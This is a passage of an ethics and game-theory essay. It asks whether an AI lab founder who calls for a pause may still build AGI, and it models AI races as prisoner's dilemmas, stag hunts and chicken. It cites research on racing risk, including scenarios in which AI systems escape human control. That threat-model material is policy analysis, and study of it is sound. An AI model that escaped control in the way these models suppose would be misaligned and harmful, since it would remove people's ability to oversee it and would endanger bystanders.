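Beck (2023), in *Climate hypocrisy and environmental integrity*, distinguishes hypocrisy from a lack of integrity. On his version of the pretence view, advocates of climate action who live extravagantly aren't hypocrites as long as they don't exaggerate their own efforts. But to have integrity, in Beck's account, they must also be committed to acting on the responsibilities they acknowledge. So a founder who is open about his conduct may still be doing less than he should.

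Beck also defends extravagant advocates against the complaint that they exempt themselves from their own standards. When a citizen blames an oil company for funding climate denial, she is holding it to a standard for companies, which she hasn't broken by driving to work. The head of an AI laboratory who blames another laboratory for training powerful models can't use that defence, because he is in the same business and will usually have broken the same standard himself.

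Johnson and Hourdequin continued their argument in *Environmental Values* in 2011. In 2003 Johnson had treated personal emissions reductions as optional. He thought they might keep up a campaigner's morale, test new ways of living, or reassure people who believe, wrongly in his view, that it is hypocritical to urge changes one hasn't made oneself. In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011) he accepts that people have an obligation to reduce their own emissions, but still denies that they must cut them to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. In his view, they owe limited reductions that serve their main obligation, which is to organise and support a collective scheme.

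Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, replies that the two sides now agree that there is some obligation but disagree about how much personal restraint can achieve. She thinks people communicate something to others through their restraint, and that restraint can change the structure of the problem. Collective problems are very hard to solve when people behave like the self-interested players of traditional game theory. They are much easier to solve when people are inclined to cooperate and trust others to do the same, so Hourdequin wants moral norms that encourage restraint.

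After these concessions, much of the dispute is about facts. Hourdequin's case is fairly weak for a single motorist, whose neighbours may not notice that she has stopped driving on Sundays. It should be stronger where there are few participants and they watch one another closely. Johnson's own account suggests this, because he says that real cases come closest to the parable when there are very many users who can't easily communicate. The heads of the main AI laboratories can easily communicate, but that doesn't settle whether they would respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too or by trying to get ahead.

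### From the driver to the laboratory

The defence of Musk's conduct relies on an analogy between founding a laboratory and driving a car: you may do either until the law forbids everyone to. But a founder differs from someone out for a Sunday drive in at least four ways, and some of the arguments above depend on those differences.

Johnson's argument assumes that no one person's use does any harm, and he says that he doesn't mean it to apply to someone whose use could damage the commons by itself. A frontier laboratory is much closer to that exception than any driver is, since one of its systems might do serious damage even if every other laboratory had closed. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument also fits a laboratory poorly. He thinks an act is easier to call a cause when it is unusual, and very few organisations train models at the frontier, while millions of people drive.

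The founder can still say that his rivals would build the same system without him. That argument depends on how much a new laboratory changes the outcome, not on its size. Musk could also point out that X.AI started without a model, but that defence would work only until it caught up with its rivals. Johnson's positive claim, that one should work for an agreement, still holds despite the difference in size between a laboratory and a herder. It may even be stronger, because a few large users can do much more than one herder to bring about an agreement.

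**Starting something new.** The driver already has a car and perhaps a job that she can't reach without it. Johnson thinks that a heavy sacrifice reduces a person's responsibility, and that the case for holding back alone is stronger when it requires less sacrifice. A founder who hasn't started yet gives up an opportunity by staying out, but he doesn't have to dismiss anyone or break a contract. If he was already warning about the danger when he began, he also can't say, as Johnson's herders could, that he innocently took up the activity years before it became dangerous.

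Being new to the business matters mainly because it makes the excuse of hardship less plausible. An eighteen-year-old who buys her first car isn't obviously doing anything worse than her father, who has driven for thirty years. If driving is permissible for him, it should be permissible for her too. Nor does being new affect the other part of the defence, since someone can sincerely want a rule for everyone whether he is already in the business or about to enter it. Swift's excuse can also hold if the existing laboratories really are so careless that leaving the field to them is unacceptable.

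**Profit.** Benefiting from the absence of a rule doesn't make it dishonest to want the rule, though many people find it suspicious that a founder could grow rich from the thing he wants restricted. Johnson's herders earn their living from the pasture, and the woman who campaigns for a higher tax keeps the money she would pay under it. Johnson also thinks that society can't expect companies to adopt costly protective measures voluntarily, because this would put them at a disadvantage against less scrupulous competitors. He condemns only firms and individuals who actively oppose agreements that would "level the playing field".

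But the prospect of profit doesn't excuse the founder either. In discussing the pebbles, Johnson says that greed excuses nobody, and that having to give up a reward does little to explain why people needn't restrain themselves. He is much more sympathetic to throwers who would otherwise go without necessities, but a billionaire can't claim that. Cohen would also ask what happens to the money. A founder who says he is competing only because he must could spend a large share of the proceeds on getting the rule passed. If he doesn't, it would be fair to ask why.

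**People who did not consent.** Hobbes's rules protect the people who are supposed to keep them, and the herders ruin their own pasture, so in both cases people who fail to agree mostly harm one another. A dangerous AI system could harm people who have no part in the race. A driver's emissions also contribute to harm to strangers, including people who aren't born yet. Hedberg gives the examples of Tuvalu and Vanuatu, island nations that may disappear under the rising sea. The driver's best defence was that her own share is too small to hurt any of these people, which is harder for the founder of a frontier laboratory to claim.

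Johnson said throwing the pebbles is wrong because people already agree not to contribute to the death of the innocent. So a founder who believes advanced AI might kill a great many people can't say he is waiting for a rule about it. He could reply that imposing a risk is different from killing, and that societies permit many risks to bystanders, such as those from aircraft. That is true, but airlines fly under public safety rules, and a founder who calls for regulation is saying that AI doesn't yet have adequate ones.

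A promise to stop if the other laboratories stop doesn't solve this problem, because it is addressed to his competitors. The people at risk haven't agreed to anything, and his preference for a pause doesn't reduce their danger. He could justify his laboratory to them with good evidence that it leaves them no worse off, or makes them safer, than if he had stayed out. His belief that he is more careful than his rivals is not enough, since they probably believe the same about themselves.

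## When is it rational to compete in a race you want stopped?

A founder who wrongs nobody by competing may still defeat his own purpose. If he wants the race to end, he needs some reason to think that joining it helps, or at least that staying out would leave him worse off and achieve nothing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can help him decide whether to join. The answer depends on how dangerous he thinks the race is and how his entry would change that danger.

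### Inadequate equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only their own conduct. It can still be a bad situation. When everyone at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down sees nothing, so they all keep standing, although they would see just as well if everyone sat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, calls some of these situations inadequate equilibria. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about why societies leave problems unsolved when many people know the solution. His main example is the intravenous formula that hospitals give babies who can't digest food normally. For decades, the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil. In a trial he cites, 37 per cent of the babies on soybean oil died or needed a new liver, compared with 9 per cent of those on fish oil. Yet by his account, only one American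 hospital could provide the fish-oil formula as late as 2012.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups:

- **The people who decide are not the people who would benefit.** A scientist who ran the large study needed to convince doctors would get little credit for it, because journals reward discoveries and not confirmations.
- **People who know something can't convince those who need to know it.** The owner of a sound used car can't prove that it is sound by saying so, because the owner of a bad one would say the same.
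- **Everyone is stuck in a Nash equilibrium that is worse than another one.** Buyers use the classified-ads site Craigslist because the sellers are there, and sellers use it because the buyers are there, so a better site would start out empty.

All of these have counterparts among AI laboratories. Founders and investors collect the profits but share the danger with strangers. Rivals can't tell from a laboratory's statements whether it would gladly stop if they did or is bluffing. Researchers go where there is money for computing power, and investors fund the laboratories that have the researchers, so a laboratory that slows down alone may lose both.

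In the broad sense, an inadequate equilibrium is any Nash equilibrium that is worse for the participants than another outcome they could reach only by changing together. Yudkowsky sometimes uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the better outcome would also be stable once people reached it. Those cases frustrate him, but he isn't surprised when people fail to reach a good outcome that each of them would then gain by abandoning. Roughly speaking, AI laboratories would need a law to maintain a pause that each would gain by breaking, but only enough trust in one another to start a pause that would be stable.

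### The comment defending Musk

Critch (2024) argues in *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* that a laboratory can do good by openly building AGI while working to have it regulated. One reader commented that the post had shifted their view of Musk a bit, and that they had come to think it unfair that people mock him for calling for a pause and then starting a laboratory.

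In the commenter's view, Musk had gone out of his way to get AI regulated. He had talked to Congress and state governors and supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. (Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written from the side of the bill's backers, singles out his endorsement as the most exciting one.) When regulation didn't come, he tried to build AGI in a way he thought better. The commenter suggests that this may be an example of "follower-conditional leadership". On this reading, Musk took real action to move everyone to a better equilibrium, failed, and went back to the dominant strategy, the choice that is best for him whatever the others do.

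The commenter defends Musk only against those who rolled their eyes when he founded a laboratory after asking everyone to stop. The commenter still thinks that he is "causing vast harms" and that his overall strategy is harmful. Another reader replied that Musk had been the first to start a competitor, referring to his part in founding OpenAI, and that this seemed very harmful. If that is right, Musk helped to create the equilibrium now used to excuse his new laboratory.

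The commenter puts "follower-conditional leadership" in quotation marks but gives no source for it. A similar idea appears in Yudkowsky's book, where a visitor from a better-run world can't understand why people on Earth find it so hard to change together. In his world, people commit to acting at a set time if enough others do the same. The nearest thing he can find on Earth is Kickstarter, which collects pledges for a project and charges backers only if the pledges reach a target. Follower-conditional leadership adds a leader, who offers to go first and goes through with it only if enough others follow.

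The pause letter only partly fits this description. It called for all the laboratories to stop together, which is the right sort of condition. But Musk's signature didn't commit his own company to anything, and could hardly have done so while the company was unannounced. Sundar Pichai, whose laboratories at Google would have had to join the pause, doesn't seem to have taken the letter as an offer. Fortune quotes him as saying the people behind it "intended it, probably, as a conversation starter".

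The order of events is also a problem for the defence. Musk incorporated xAI before he signed the letter, and SB 1047 came a year later, so neither can be the failed attempt that led him to compete again. The defence has to rely on earlier efforts, such as his appeal to the governors in 2017. He was thinking about a race that year, and wrote in September that he thought competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war (Fortune, 2023).

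### When building is best whatever the others do

Whether Musk had a dominant strategy to go back to depends on what he stood to gain and lose. Suppose there are only two laboratories, and each must either build AGI or abstain. The table shows how much one laboratory values each outcome in three games. The other laboratory has the same values.

| Game | Both abstain | It builds alone | It abstains alone | Both build |
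|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The race can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma between two laboratories. If its rival abstains, a laboratory gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If its rival builds, it gets 1 by building and 0 by abstaining. Building is the dominant strategy because it gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Both laboratories therefore build and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had abstained.

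Now suppose the government imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any laboratory that builds. If the other laboratory abstains, building brings 2.5, less than the 3 for abstaining. If the other laboratory builds, building brings −0.5, less than the 0 for abstaining. Abstaining becomes the dominant strategy, and both laboratories get 3. Any penalty above 1 has the same effect, because building was better than abstaining by 1 in both cases.

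So a founder can build now and still vote for the penalty without contradicting himself. His rival will build whatever he does, so building is worth 1 to him and not building is worth 0. When he votes, he is choosing between both of them building, which is worth 1 to him, and neither building, which is worth 3. He therefore wants the penalty even though he will have to obey it, but he has no reason to stop building before it takes effect. This is a good argument, and it holds even if he is selfish.

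But a selfish founder would do even better, with a payoff of 4, under a law that stopped only his rival, so he has a motive to support rules with convenient gaps. OpenAI accuses Musk of roughly this, because a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would not have restricted his new company for some time. *We're not ready* supports a much broader pause if regulation enforced it worldwide. The pause would cover work on capabilities beyond the current state of the art, the manufacture of more chips for large training runs, and any new algorithms that would help significantly. It would have restricted a newcomer who still had to buy most of his chips at least as much as it restricted the leaders.

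The size of the penalty also matters. If it is only 0.5, both laboratories still build and each ends up with 0.5, which is worse than having no law. A founder who supports only weak regulation therefore can't use this argument.

A promise can't replace a penalty either. Suppose each founder commits to stopping if the other does. Once his rival has stopped, a founder gains by breaking his word, since building alone brings 4 and keeping the promise brings 3. His rival can see this too and has little reason to trust the promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, these commitments need enforcement, such as inspections and a fine.

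### When trust would be enough

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. The table differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the payoff for building alone, which is now 2, perhaps because AGI is dangerous even to its owner. The founder would now rather abstain if his rival abstains, but would still rather build if his rival builds. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both abstain and one where both build.

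The founder's best choice depends on how likely he thinks his rival is to abstain. Call that probability *q*. Abstaining brings 3 if the rival abstains and 0 if he doesn't, so it is worth 3*q* on average. Building brings 2 if the rival abstains and 1 if he doesn't, so it is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Abstaining is better when 3*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, or when *q* is greater than one half. A founder who thinks his rival will probably abstain should therefore abstain too, even if no law requires it.

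This is an inadequate equilibrium in Yudkowsky's narrower sense, because the better outcome would be stable once the laboratories reached it. Each laboratory may need only assurance that the other has stopped. If inspectors could provide that, neither would want to start again.

The commenter's defence of Musk has a problem here, because a stag hunt has no dominant strategy for him to go back to. If building is best whatever the others do, a leader who persuades them to pause will be tempted to keep building himself. If the best choice depends on what the others do, a founder who builds is acting on a guess about his rivals, and he should be ready to stop when that guess changes.

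The more laboratories there are, the harder it is for each to be assured that the rest will stop. Suppose that a founder benefits from stopping only if every rival stops too, and that he should stop only if this is more likely than not. He gives each rival, independently, an 80 per cent chance of stopping. With three rivals, the chance that they all stop is about 51 per cent, so he should stop too. With four it is about 41 per cent, and he should build. A newcomer who says he is competing only because the others won't stop may therefore be helping to make it irrational for them to stop.

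Talk alone may not help much. Even a founder who has already decided to build does better if his rival abstains (2 instead of 1), so he would promise to abstain whether or not he meant it. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) studied a related problem experimentally in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*. Each group member chose how much effort to make, and the lowest effort in the group limited what everyone could earn. Everyone would have done best if all had chosen the highest effort, which was also a Nash equilibrium. Yet neither a leader who only made suggestions nor one who moved first was enough to get groups out of a bad equilibrium. This counts against the hope that one famous signature could move an industry, but it is weak evidence about what inspectors or treaties could achieve, because the game had neither.

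### When a rival's building is a reason to stay out

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Whoever swerves is humiliated, but if neither does, both may die. For the laboratories, building alone has a payoff of 4, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but if both build, each gets −1. A founder should therefore build if his rival abstains, but stay out and accept 0 if his rival builds.

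If the founder thinks his rival will stop with probability *q*, building is worth 4*q* − (1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 1, and abstaining is worth 3*q*. Building is better only when *q* is greater than one half, so in chicken he should build only if he expects his rival to stop. This is the reverse of the stag hunt, where he should build if he expects his rival to build.

Musk said that he founded xAI because a pause wasn't realistic. That reasoning works in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt but fails in chicken, where a player who expects the others to carry on does better by staying out. Musk could still support a law, since a penalty above 1 makes abstaining dominant in chicken too, but he couldn't justify building while he waited for it.

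In the game of chicken, a driver can gain an advantage by visibly throwing away his steering wheel, because the other driver then has to swerve. A laboratory might likewise commit itself so early and heavily that its rivals give up. But xAI entered in 2023, when its rivals had already been working for years, so it was badly placed to deter them.

Someone who thinks the race will probably kill everyone isn't necessarily playing chicken, as some rough numbers show. Suppose a founder values a catastrophe at −100, a place in a race that ends well at 10, and watching such a race from outside at 0. He thinks the others have a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if he stays out, so staying out is worth −60 to him.

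If his entry makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 70 per cent, building is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 100, which is −67, and he should stay out. If his entry leaves the risk at 60 per cent, building is worth −56, and he should join. If it somehow lowers the risk to 50 per cent, building is worth −45, which is better still.

So the belief that the race is probably fatal isn't by itself a reason for him to stay out, because a bystander would die along with the competitors. He must also believe that one more competitor adds to the danger. With these numbers, he should stay out if his entry raises the risk by more than about 3.6 percentage points. If he also counts other people's deaths, a much smaller increase is enough.

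Musk's defenders have to argue that his laboratory lowers the risk, or at least doesn't raise it. According to Fortune, its stated goal at launch was to develop AGI safely. But a careful laboratory could still raise the risk if it made its rivals less careful.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out their view in a table much like the one above, and then rejects it. It argues that racing is dangerous because competitors give up some safety for speed, that the prize may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The last point is a problem for all three games, because they assume the founder can't affect the rival's choice. If his decision to build provokes a rival who would otherwise have abstained, then even in the prisoner's dilemma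 he gets 1 by building and 3 by abstaining, so he should abstain.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. It argues that the race is so dangerous that each state would rather stop if the other did too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

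How much danger does it take to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt? A philosophy teacher worked this out in an online essay in 2026, with a simple model:

1. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0.
2. If someone builds, the winner's system escapes control with probability *p*, and everyone suffers a loss of *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W*.
3. Building while the rival abstains is therefore worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.
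4. This is less than 0 when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that level of risk, a laboratory would rather abstain if its rival does, and the game is a stag hunt.

The threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI laboratory Anthropic, have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. So unless they think winning would be remarkably good, they should be willing to stop if they can trust the others to stop.

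The model never produces a game of chicken, because it assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a second competitor adds nothing to the risk. The essay accepts that this assumption could be wrong. If a losing laboratory's system could also escape control, then at high levels of risk a laboratory would do best to abstain whatever its rival did, and a founder who believed this would have no excuse for building.

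Founders may value winning more than the essay suggests. A reader pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could determine whether a person in power dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who believes that may accept a high risk and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. He would struggle to defend the choice to the people whose lives he is risking along with his own.

A bigger problem is that the competitors disagree about the danger. Suppose Musk is in a stag hunt, but one of his rivals thinks the risk is negligible and so is in a prisoner's dilemma. The rival will build regardless of what Musk does, so Musk's best reply is to build too. One such confident competitor is enough to prevent the better equilibrium, and in 2023 such people were easy to find. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called it "an absurd use of our time" to keep debating whether AI would wipe out humanity.

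A law can deal with a competitor like that within one country, but countries have no government above them, so they depend much more on trust and inspection. A founder who says he is trapped should therefore ask for both a law at home and some way for rival countries to check on one another.

### Could four people stop it?

In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that the trap is as strong as people say. She points out that the people who warn that AI is a huge danger but say they are caught in the race include Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. These four are extremely rich and powerful, and one of them was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four discussed it and decided that they all wanted one.

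Grace expects people to bring up China, and asks what exactly the obstacle is there. Perhaps, she says, none of the four has the Chinese leader's phone number, or he won't talk to them, or they have nothing he wants. She clearly finds these explanations unconvincing, and she thinks the four could try harder.

The four could fairly reply that they don't control every laboratory, and that a competitor who stayed out of the agreement could hire their staff and win over their investors. Competition law might also forbid such an agreement unless the government approved it. And the four don't all trust one another, as Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. In a stag hunt, distrust is enough to keep everyone building.

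These replies explain why the four might fail, but not why they shouldn't try. People who can get a meeting with almost anyone could overcome any of these difficulties. Grace's argument also weakens the comparison between a founder and a driver, because a driver can't call all the other drivers.

Fortune's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports Musk's proposal that rival laboratories review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Such reviews could build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires, because each laboratory would learn what the others had made. But they would come after the training that the pause letter's signatories wanted to stop, so they would make the race more open, though not necessarily slower.

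### Competing as a means of reform

The comment about Musk supports the claim that a founder may build once reform has failed, but not the claim that his building helps to bring reform about. Someone who tries to change the rules, fails and goes back to competing may have done nothing wrong, but his competing isn't part of any plan for reform. Likewise, the woman who campaigns for a higher tax doesn't make it more likely by keeping her money.

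Critch makes the stronger claim that openly building AGI while calling for regulation can be better for the world than refusing to build it. A laboratory can spend the money it makes from developing AGI on getting AGI regulated, and its products help to prove that AGI is powerful and needs rules. Critch compares this to homeostasis, the way living things keep themselves in balance. For example, overheating makes a person sweat, which cools her down.

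Critch doesn't think this happens automatically. He says the hypocrisy has to be "sufficiently actively reformative", and that a laboratory which builds while dismissing regulation as hopeless only weakens the case for rules. Even an active reformer has to remove more risk than his laboratory adds, just as sweating works because it removes more heat than it produces. If the laboratory raises the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, his campaign has to lower it by more than four, or he would have done better not to found the laboratory.

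Critch's point about money is fairly weak in Musk's case. Musk was rich enough to pay for lobbying without a laboratory. A frontier laboratory also spends enormous sums before it earns anything, and its investors presumably expect a return rather than a campaign to restrict its product.

The argument from proof applies much better to the first laboratories to reach a new level of ability than to those that follow. Grok was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own estimate, so it can't have proved much that people didn't already know. A later model that led the field might prove something new, but it would also show investors how much money they could make.

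Influence is perhaps the best reason to build, although Critch doesn't list it. Politicians listen to people who run laboratories, and only someone with a laboratory can offer to shut one down. Musk is on Grace's list because he has xAI, and a promise from him to stop would now matter to the other three. But if he had stayed out, there would have been one fewer person to persuade. He also hardly needed xAI to get a hearing from politicians, since he had addressed the governors six years before founding it.

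A founder can use this kind of influence by offering to stop if other laboratories do. He can specify which ones and say what evidence he would accept that they had stopped. If they refuse, he goes on building and is no worse off than before, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

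## Does founding another laboratory make the danger worse?

A founder who offers to stop if his rivals stop may still have made things worse by starting. The games in the last section had a fixed number of players already in the race, but founding a laboratory adds one. The other laboratories then have one more competitor to fear and to bid against for chips and researchers, and a pause needs one more party's consent.

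This objection applies even if Musk meant every word of the pause letter, because founding another laboratory could still have increased the danger it described. His defenders have to show either that an extra competitor makes little difference, or that a careful one does enough good to make up for it.

### A race with one more team

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which teams can give up safety for speed. The first team to finish decides what happens to everyone. The model works like this:

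1. There are *n* teams. Each has an ability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. A large *μ* means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins.
3. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for all the teams.
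4. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *δ* raises its chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains *esδ*/*μ*. But it has also made its own system more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *δ*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), and that is the safety level at which no team wants to change. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.)

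With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent with three teams and 80 per cent with five. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it loses little by making its own victory less safe. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If *e* falls to one half, two teams take every precaution, and the risk with three teams is 33 per cent.

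Surprisingly, more information makes the race more dangerous in this model. If everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader has a safety level of *s* and is ahead by *Δ*, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. It will try this if it prefers such a victory to losing. The leader can prevent that by choosing a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, but at any higher level the runner-up would try to overtake it. Two teams with *μ* and *e* at 1 are on average a third apart, so the average risk is 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when they know nothing. Inspections may still be a good idea, because inspectors can check whether laboratories are keeping to a limit. But publishing who is ahead, with no limit in place, could make the race more dangerous.

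The rule about extra teams has an exception, which is the model's strongest support for someone like Musk founding a laboratory. Extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own ability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be skilled enough to win without cutting corners.

Musk doesn't fit the exception very well, because he added a team and, given his quarrel with OpenAI, a good deal of enmity. If xAI caught up with the leaders, it would also shorten the leading team's lead, and in the version of the model with full information, that team's safety depends on the length of its lead. But the model leaves out founders' usual defence, that their laboratory would be more responsible than the others, because all its teams dislike disaster equally and get the same safety from the same precautions.

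### Fear of disaster may not slow the race

A founder might say that he, at least, will be careful when it matters, because he knows how bad a disaster would be. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this knowledge may not restrain him. Tan considers two players who could each deploy AGI first. It is worth *V* to the winner and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, and if it isn't, both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

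- For the player who deploys first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- For the player who comes second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position a player prefers. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

As an invented example, let *I* be 10, *π* be 80 per cent and *D* be 1,000. A player would rather go first than second if AGI is worth more than 12.5. But deploying it has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 262.5, because there is a one-in-five chance of losing 1,000. Between those two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each player deploys despite expecting to lose by it. If *D* doubles to 2,000, the upper limit rises to 512.5 and the lower one stays the same, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. Tan contrasts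 this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

The result is worse still if a player thinks he is safer than his rival, a case Tan calls "benevolent preemption". Going first then brings a further benefit of *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. Suppose a founder puts his own chance at 80 per cent and his rival's at 75. The extra benefit is 50, five times the cost of deploying, so he would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to him. A founder who fears disaster more therefore has a stronger reason to hurry. Tan gives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk as examples, and says that Musk presented xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google.

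However, the cancellation effect follows almost directly from Tan's assumptions. A player who waits gets the second payoff, which assumes that the rival deploys at once and is just as likely to cause a disaster. Waiting never leads to a world where nobody deploys, and it never gives safety researchers more time. If it could do either, *D* would no longer cancel out, and a large *D* would again be a reason to hold back. Tan answers that the race is already under way, so players should expect their opponents to accelerate. This may be true near the end of a race, but it was much less obvious in early 2023.

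Tan's model gives a reason to doubt a founder's promise to be careful later, because he would make that decision under the same pressure as everyone else. It doesn't show that a third player would add to the danger, because it starts with two. Tan also thinks voluntary pauses won't work, since they don't change the payoffs, and would rather make the winner share the prize. With the numbers above, the winner would have to give up about 49 per cent of the prize before he waited as long as the two players' joint interest required.

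*Against racing to AGI*, by contrast, argues that racing is not rational for states. It attributes four assumptions to people who want their country to race: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or will. It first argues that racing would be a mistake even if all four were true, then questions the second and the fourth.

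Part of its argument also applies to companies. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of AI systems before a more powerful one replaces it. A good deal of safety research also consists of tests for deciding when a developer should stop, which are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

*Against racing to AGI* also lists several catastrophes that would remain possible even if AI systems did what their makers wanted. For example, a small group could use such systems to seize power, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to them that they lost control of their institutions. Musk's plan to build a truth-seeking AI that favours humanity is meant to avoid only one kind of disaster. The paper also expects that rivals will be able to steal or copy the leading system. If they can, coming first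 may not give a careful founder the control he sought by entering the race.

The most recent of these papers, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), argues that a race between the United States and China carries three dangers: one's own side might lose, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI. Another American company has little effect on the risk of war, except perhaps by making the race look more serious from Beijing. But a race between companies also carries the danger of losing control. Rendall and colleagues expect competitors to divert time and staff from safety, and to become more secretive, which makes it harder for the public to discuss the risks.

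### "Someone else would have done it"

Founders can reply that AGI is coming whether or not they take part. Philosophers call this kind of claim replaceability, the idea that an act makes little difference because someone else would have done it anyway. Bernard Williams (1973) gave a well-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job in a laboratory that works on them. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

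If only the results matter, George should take the job. Williams used the case to argue that other things matter too, including a person's own convictions. But even if Williams was wrong, a founder can't rely on the example, because George would fill an existing post that another chemist will take if he declines. As far as anyone knows, if Musk hadn't incorporated xAI, no more reckless founder would have taken his place, and there would have been one fewer frontier laboratory.

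A better version of the argument is that xAI used people and chips that other companies would have used anyway. Most of its first team had worked at Google or DeepMind, and many would presumably have kept building AI elsewhere. The thousands of processors Musk bought would have gone to other customers. So xAI's effect on the race was smaller than its size suggests, and it may even have slowed the leaders slightly by drawing researchers away from them.

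A new laboratory may slow the leaders, but that doesn't necessarily make them safer. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race ahead partly because a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. They doubt that it would. If Aschenbrenner is right, though, a newcomer that takes staff from the leader and then catches up removes the time the leader could have used to be careful. Musk also brought a great deal of new money into the industry, which eventually pays for more chips and trains more researchers.

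*Against racing to AGI* answers a similar objection about states, which is that if a rival is racing, most of the danger exists anyway and joining in adds only a little. The paper replies that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which holds back makes its rivals less likely to do so. It takes no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what.

This reply is weaker against Musk than against a government. OpenAI and Google were already building more powerful models in early 2023, and it is hard to believe that they would have stopped because he stayed out. But they could choose how fast to go and how long to test each model before releasing it. Those choices depend partly on how many competitors are close behind, so another laboratory could lead them to move faster and test less, even if they would have continued without it.

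The argument is also odd when many people use it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. The head of any one of them could correctly say that the other 71 would continue without him, but the 72 projects together are the race. Johnson's herders face the same problem, except that AI projects differ enormously in size, and the few at the frontier matter far more than the rest.

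### How small a difference decides it

The previous section showed when entering the race is good for the founder. A similar calculation shows when it is good for everyone. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Without the newcomer, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The newcomer has a 15 per cent chance of becoming the leader, and because he is careful, the risk would then be only 10 per cent. But his entry makes his rivals hurry, which adds 2 percentage points to the risk if one of them leads. The total risk with him in the race is:

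0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 22% = 1.5% + 18.7% = 20.2%

So the founder has slightly increased the total risk, even though his laboratory is half as dangerous as the others. His extra care lowers the total by 1.5 points, because it helps only if he leads, which is unlikely. His entry also makes his rivals hurry, and the added risk when one of them leads raises the total by 1.7 points. He would break even if his entry added about 1.8 points to his rivals' risk.

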